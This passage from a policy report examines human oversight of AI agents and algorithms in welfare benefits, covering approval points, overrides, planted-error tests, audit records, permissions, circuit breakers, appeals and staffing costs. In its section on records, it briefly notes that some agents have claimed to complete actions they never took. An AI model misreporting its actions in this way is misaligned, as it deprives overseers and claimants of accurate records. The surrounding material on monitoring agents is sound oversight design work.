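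The most detailed proposals for benefits are in *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub. De Liban is the lawyer who sued Arkansas over its home care algorithm. The recommendations cover fixed formulas as well as AI, and draw on a workshop with officials, advocates and people who receive benefits. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban argue that the most effective protection is to ask first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it doesn't. They acknowledge that research hasn't established which forms of oversight work best for benefits.

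### Where the chain should stop

People who have to approve every action an agent takes start approving without reading, but an agent that rarely stops for approval can do damage that nobody can undo. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a compromise in which software sorts each proposed action by how reversible it is and how much harm it would do if wrong. Fixed rules block the most dangerous actions and allow the low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similar criteria and would relax approval requirements only as an agent proves reliable.

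In a benefits case, an agent could ask for a missing payslip by itself, because an unnecessary request does little harm. Stopping someone's payments should need approval, since the person may miss the rent before anyone restores the money.

How easy a check is to carry out also matters. Comparing one payslip with one recorded figure takes less than a minute, but an official who sees only the final award would have to repeat much of the chain to find a mistake in that figure. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness in approving an agent's general plan, which doesn't show a wrong detail in a later action. An early check on a fact that many later steps use can therefore be more useful than a signature at the end.

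The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests reducing it by pausing only the steps that depend on the approval. While an official confirms the income, for example, the agent could still verify the address.

Approval points are already common. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. This figure doesn't show whether the stops were in the right places or whether people read what they approved.

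### Approving without refusing

Another rule lets software approve a claim but requires a person to decide every refusal. It addresses the failure in Michigan, where software issued fraud findings against people with no official involved. California already applies a version of this rule to health insurers. Staff have to spend time on refusals, and some wrong approvals go through.

Wisconsin came close to this arrangement during the pandemic, when its unemployment agency used a Google tool to clear a backlog of claims. Ho and colleagues report that the backlog was gone within a month, and officials stressed that the tool had not denied anyone benefits. But a state audit projected weekly error rates of 5.5% to 26.8%, and found that the agency had tested accuracy only at the start. It isn't clear how these rates compare with the staff's. The case shows that such a rule can speed up payments,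 but that approvals need checking too.

Under this rule, software can still harm people without formally refusing a claim, by approving an award that is too low or repeatedly requesting documents until the claimant gives up. An agency can prevent some of this harm by sending a person any claim still undecided after a set number of days, and by treating a cut in an existing award as a refusal.

The rule suits benefits and insurance coverage better than treatment. Renewing a blood thinner for someone with a new stomach ulcer is an approval that could kill them. For prescriptions, the agency or clinic has to decide drug by drug which actions are dangerous.

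### Authority to overrule

A reviewer who finds an error needs the power to correct it, which Australia's aged care delegates lack. Without that power, the reviewer risks becoming a "liability sponge", the legal scholar Fink's term, cited in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, for someone who takes the blame for failures they couldn't realistically prevent. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want agencies to state in writing who is responsible for each decision and whether staff can replace the result or only adjust it within a margin.

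Overrides can bring back the inconsistency that a formula removes. An agency can limit this by recording the reason for each override and comparing how often staff override the software for different groups. But if overruling the software requires a written explanation and agreeing with it takes one click, busy staff will tend to agree. Asking for a short reason in both cases would remove that incentive, though it would take staff more time.

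The override rate is also useful as a warning. If it drops suddenly, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to find out why, because either the software may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. If caseworkers keep correcting the hours for people with cerebral palsy, someone with more authority should fix the system. The Australian case shows the harm of removing overrides, but it doesn't measure how many errors overrides would correct.

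### Seeing the original evidence

Reviewers often work from a summary that the software has written. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on AI-written clinical summaries that found invented statements in 1.47% of cases and omissions in 3.45%. At those rates, a reviewer would see too few errors to notice a pattern from one file to the next. A summary can also mislead when every statement in it is true. "She can walk 200 metres" gives the wrong impression if the medical report added "on her best days".

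The remedy is to show staff the original documents next to the software's reading of them, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban recommend. Reading both takes longer, and the check becomes a formality if a payslip is behind a link that nobody opens. Showing an image of the payslip beside the recorded income would make the comparison hard to avoid.

In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, wrong advice from an algorithm influenced people less when they had made their own judgement first. An agency could therefore have reviewers enter the income themselves before they see the software's figure. Doing this for every field would use up most of the time the software saves, so it makes most sense for proposed refusals that depend on one or two facts.

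### Escalation and random review

Dinc and Ardic propose automatic escalation when an agent's confidence falls below a threshold. But an agent can be confidently wrong, so a benefits agency should also use triggers that don't depend on the agent's confidence, such as conflicting records, a missing document or a request from the claimant. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) also proposes concentrating human attention on actions that affect people other than the one who gave the agent its task, which in welfare includes nearly every decision.

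Too many escalations can overwhelm the staff who receive them, and staff also have to understand them. Ho and colleagues describe a state that used rule-based automation for food benefits but trained its workers poorly. When the software marked cases for individual review in comments, some workers thought a colleague was avoiding work.

Random review covers the cases that the system did not escalate. The American unemployment insurance program has used it for years. The Labor Department audits 60 to 100 decisions from each state every quarter, and a state's performance is acceptable if at least 75% of them pass. Between 2010 and 2019, states met that standard only 52% of the time.

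The audits were therefore good at revealing poor decisions, but they put little pressure on states to improve. A state that falls short usually only has to file a corrective action plan. States filed 874 such plans for various failings in 2022, and many of Washington's were a few sentences long. A sample of 100 is also too small to reveal rare errors.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Random review works only if reviewers can recognise errors. An agency can test this by planting known errors among the real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch, as was suggested for Utah's pilot.

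*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which concerns AI developers' own research, proposes measuring a whole chain of checks the same way, by the share of planted flaws that both the AI monitors and the people miss. It reports that no comparable test of the human reviewers has been published. Reviewers in health and welfare need such a test just as much.

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI reviewers with this method, using 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. An agency that plants errors should therefore remove facts as well as change numbers, for example by taking out the page of a medical report that supports the claim.

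Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which an agency should also count, and he doesn't know how closely his planted errors resemble real ones. The test becomes a formality if the errors are obvious or reviewers learn to recognise the fake files.

Planted errors may also help train reviewers. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, one silent defect made the program fail to subtract refunds. Testing cancelled charges, a closely related case, would not have revealed it. Participants handled the defects better in the second round, although the improvement may have come from general practice with the task.

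### Records and permissions

A record of each step should show what information went in, where it came from, what came out and who approved it. Without one, an agency may be unable to explain its own decisions. De Liban told Axios that Arkansas had nobody on staff who could explain how its algorithm worked until more than a year and a half after the state started using it.

The record of the agent's actions should come from the software that carries out its requests, because some agents have claimed to complete actions that they never took. Keeping this record takes up storage space and creates more sensitive data to protect. Someone also has to be assigned to read it; otherwise it will be useful only after a scandal.

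Restricting an agent's permissions limits the damage it can do when other checks fail. An agent that reads payslips could be allowed to open uploaded documents and enter draft figures, but not to change bank details or issue payments. Prakash and colleagues propose a register for health care that gives every agent a named owner, a defined scope, and a procedure for withdrawing its access when it is taken out of use. This addresses the old permissions and unclear ownership they found in health systems.

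The full framework has been tested only in a computer simulation, where it reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. That result depends heavily on assumptions about how often problems occur and how often each arrangement detects them. When a simulated organisation stopped putting the framework into practice partway through, about 80% of the benefit disappeared. An out-of-date register would likewise be only a formality.

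### When to stop the system

Staged autonomy also needs a way to reduce an agent's autonomy after it has been granted. *ClinGuard* (2026), a proposal for agents that coordinate hospital care, grants autonomy separately for each combination of task, version of the care pathway and hospital unit. An agent that has qualified to schedule follow-ups on one ward would have to qualify again on another. If results for some patient groups fall behind, or another measure crosses a set limit, a "circuit breaker" automatically reduces the agent's autonomy. Staff also have an emergency stop. The project has a demonstration version, which is much weaker evidence than a trial with patients.

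Stopping an agent doesn't reverse what it has done. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may fail when actions are irreversible, so the limits have to trigger early. Amanda Renteria, who runs the government technology non-profit Code for America, advised states in Axios to try a system in small counties first and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban likewise want dashboards that show a surge in one kind of notice.

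Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a week and 12% of them, or 1,200, are adverse. If claims are independent, chance will rarely push the number above 1,300, so a jump to 1,400 should stop the system from proposing refusals until someone finds the cause. But suppose 200 claimants have irregular pay, and adverse decisions among them double from 24 to 48. The total rises by only 24, which is within the normal weekly variation, so the agency would miss the change unless it tracked this group separately.

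A small pilot has the same problem. A county with 100 claims a week would receive about two from people with irregular pay, so a new fault affecting them could go unnoticed for months. The pilot is still worthwhile because it limits how many people a large fault can harm.

Stopping the software also requires people who can take over. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to switch quickly to a process without AI, but an agency can't do that if it has already cut their jobs. A less demanding fallback is to let the software keep approving simple claims while people handle everything else.

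### Notice, appeal and money in the meantime

Claimants often know facts that nobody in the agency can see. When software links records from different databases, the claimant is better placed than staff to notice that a record belongs to someone else, as Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban point out. A good notice therefore lists the facts behind the decision, such as "monthly income of £1,410, from your payslip of 3 May", and explains how to correct them.

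An appeal then needs a decision-maker who can reach a different result. According to the same report, hearing officers often defer to the algorithm or have no other criteria to apply because the algorithm has replaced the earlier ones. AI may also be used in the appeal itself. Ho and colleagues describe a tool for Nevada's unemployment appeals that reads hearing transcripts and recommends a decision, reportedly cutting the time from several hours to five minutes. Officials say a person reviews every recommendation, but a second AI system could still influence the outcome when a claimant appeals against the first system's mistake.

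Continuing an existing benefit until the appeal ends prevents much of the harm from a wrong decision. The agency will pay some people who turn out to be ineligible and may not get the money back. The protection is of little use if claimants must ask for it within a few days or fear a debt they can't repay. New applicants have no benefit to continue, so they would need provisional payments or a very fast appeal.

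Continued payment is a long-established protection in American law, but no one has directly tested its effect on errors made by AI. Appeals and notices also don't help people who never receive a decision.

### Independent evaluation and payment terms

Both the organisation that runs a system and its vendor have reasons to choose flattering measures of it. The US tax agency's telephone helpline shows what outside evaluation can add. Congress's auditors began testing it in the 1970s by asking tax questions and marking the answers. Ho and colleagues recount that the agency disputed the auditors' methods, then built its own system of test calls in 1988, which the auditors checked. In 2023 the agency reported that 91.4% of its answers on tax law were correct.

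The auditors also examined an early trial of software that guided staff on what to ask callers. Accuracy seemed to have risen by 21 percentage points, but the agency hadn't considered whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further funding until there had been more testing. A less independent evaluator might have accepted the apparent improvement.

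Ho and colleagues want agencies to match the effort of evaluating software to its risk, with spot checks for software that scans documents and field experiments for software that decides claims. They also want agencies to measure the accuracy of their staff first, as a baseline for the software. Evaluation costs money and takes time, and it becomes a formality if it happens only once, before launch.

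Payment terms can undermine every other oversight mechanism. A vendor that earns a share of savings, as in Medicare's WISeR model, gains from wrong refusals that nobody contests. A flat fee per case would remove that reward but still favour speed. A better contract would deduct money for errors found by independent review of a random sample of cases, whether or not the claimant complained, and penalise wrong refusals at least as heavily as wrong approvals. Staff need similar terms, and Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn against rewarding them for fast decisions. These terms are untested, and they could fail if the budget depends on savings from refusals.

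### One design for the benefits chain

The table applies these mechanisms to the nine-step benefits chain, assuming that an agent gathers and reads the evidence and a fixed formula calculates the award.

| Step | What the software can do alone | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Application | Help the person complete the form | Staff call a sample of people who gave up |
| 2. Identity check | Confirm a match | A person handles every failure |
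| 3. Evidence gathering | Request and file documents | The record keeps "not received" separate from "no" |
| 4. Data matching | Propose a match | The claimant can dispute it before the agency relies on it |
| 5. Extraction of facts | Enter draft figures | The claimant sees the figures, and staff compare any that would cause a refusal with the documents |
| 6. Eligibility | Approve | A person decides every refusal |
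| 7. Amount | Apply the formula | Staff recheck a random sample and can override the result |
| 8. Payment or notice | Pay approved awards | Refusal notices list the facts used |
| 9. Later review | Continue or raise an award | A person approves every cut, and payments continue during an appeal |

Showing claimants the figures at step 5 costs the agency little and could catch errors before they affect later steps. But the agency must not treat a claimant's silence as agreement that they are ineligible, the way Michigan treated silence as guilt. It also needs another way to reach people who can't use the website.

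Suppose the agency makes 10,000 decisions a week and a review takes 10 minutes. Reviewing all of them takes 1,667 hours, or about 42 full-time reviewers at 40 hours a week. If 12% of the decisions are adverse, reviewing only those takes 200 hours, or 5 reviewers.

The cheaper plan leaves 8,800 decisions unread. Some will be awards that are too low, perhaps because the agent read fortnightly pay as weekly pay and doubled the claimant's income. These claimants receive an approval letter and may never suspect a mistake. The plan also misses people who failed the identity check or gave up on the forms, because the agency never made a decision about them.

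A mixed plan adds work to cover these gaps. The number of cases and the times are illustrative.

| Work | Cases a week | Minutes each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed adverse decisions | 1,200 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Other escalated cases | 300 | 20 | 2.5 |
| Random 5% of the remaining 8,500 | 425 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Calls to people who gave up | 100 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Planted errors | 60 | 10 | 0.3 |
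| **Total** | **2,085** | | **10.4** |

After four weeks, the agency would have results from 240 planted errors. If reviewers caught 60% of them, the true catch rate would probably be between 54% and 66%.

Ten minutes may be too short for a disability claim with a long medical report. If each adverse decision took 30 minutes, the total would rise to about 20 reviewers, still half the number needed to review every decision for 10 minutes. Neither figure includes appeals, training or leave. *When Agents Act Unwatched* describes how reducing supervision moves checking work elsewhere. People still have to define the agent's authority beforehand, and repair mistakes and handle disputes afterwards. An agency that counts only the caseworker hours it saves will overestimate the benefit of automation.

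### The case for less human involvement

Human review can also harm people by making them wait. During much of 2020, more than a third of American unemployment applicants waited over a month for benefits, according to Ho and colleagues. Early in the pandemic, about 250,000 people waited more than 70 days for a first payment. In 2023, Alaska decided only 39% of food benefit applications within the required 30 days. The state had 142 people to process applications and said it needed nearly 200.

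Hiring more staff takes time. Official training for unemployment claims usually lasts six to eight weeks, and experienced staff have to stop their own work to teach the newcomers. After California's agency hired extra people early in the pandemic, some tasks took two to five times longer.

People also make many mistakes without software. The share of food benefit refusals that were wrong or broke procedure rose from 34% in 2019 to 45% in 2023, and states face no penalty for a high rate. Some of those applicants were ineligible and only received a poor notice, so the share of wrong outcomes was lower. Even so, these figures make it hard to assume that a human decision is the safe alternative.

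Ho and colleagues add that strict testing rules for AI alone can favour a bad existing system, because nobody has to test the staff. Missouri's food benefits agency kept its understaffed manual process, which made it almost impossible for some people to get the interview they needed. A federal court found that the agency had broken the law.

These are strong arguments against making a person review every decision, but weaker ones against reviewing refusals, which are a small share of the work and do the most damage when wrong. It is better to compare arrangements by the errors, delay and access each produces, given the staff an agency can actually get.

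### Comparing the arrangements

Suppose that 10% of the 1,200 adverse decisions are wrong and that 3% of the other 8,800 decisions set the award too low. That makes 120 wrong adverse decisions and 264 low awards a week. Suppose also that reviewers catch 60% of the errors in the cases they review, and that half of the low awards come from one shared fault, which the agency can fix once reviewers have found it. The table leaves out any errors caught among escalated cases.

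| Arrangement | Reviewers | Wrong adverse decisions left | Low awards left at first | Low awards left after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0 | 120 | 264 | 264 |
| Review of adverse decisions only | 5 | 48 | 264 | 264 |
| Mixed plan | 10.4 | 48 | 256 | 128 |
| Review of everything | 42 | 48 | 106 | 53 |

At first, reviewing the random sample corrects only about eight low awards a week. It is mainly useful because it reveals the shared fault, which nobody would find by reading refusals. If the low awards had many unrelated causes, the mixed plan would do little better than reviewing adverse decisions alone.

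Reviewing every decision leaves the fewest errors if the agency has enough staff. With only 11 reviewers, it would create a queue, while the mixed plan would not. At 10 minutes a case, 11 people can review 2,640 decisions a week, so the queue would grow by 7,360 claims a week. After four weeks, a new claimant would wait about 11 weeks. The agency could avoid the queue by cutting each review to less than three minutes, but reviewers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

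Reviewing everything also doesn't help people who give up before a decision. If the agency could afford 42 reviewers, it might do more good by having some of them answer the phone. In 2021, researchers who made 2,000 calls to government offices found that fewer than 40% of those to unemployment agencies reached a person.

Even the mixed plan can fail during a surge. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming applicants eligible when a shortage of oversight staff causes delays. This would spare claimants the delay at public expense, and the expense could be large. Auditors estimate that fraud took $100 billion to $135 billion of American unemployment benefits during the pandemic, when overwhelmed staff approved many false claims. An agency could limit the loss by keeping the identity check, paying a provisional amount and reviewing each case within a fixed time.

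This comparison depends heavily on the assumed error rates. If the software's refusals were wrong 1% of the time and staff refusals 10%, requiring a person to decide every refusal could make outcomes worse. If the software were wrong in 30% of refusals, the agency shouldn't use it to propose them. An agency can estimate these rates by giving the same sample of claims to the software alone, to staff alone and to both together, and having independent experts judge the results.
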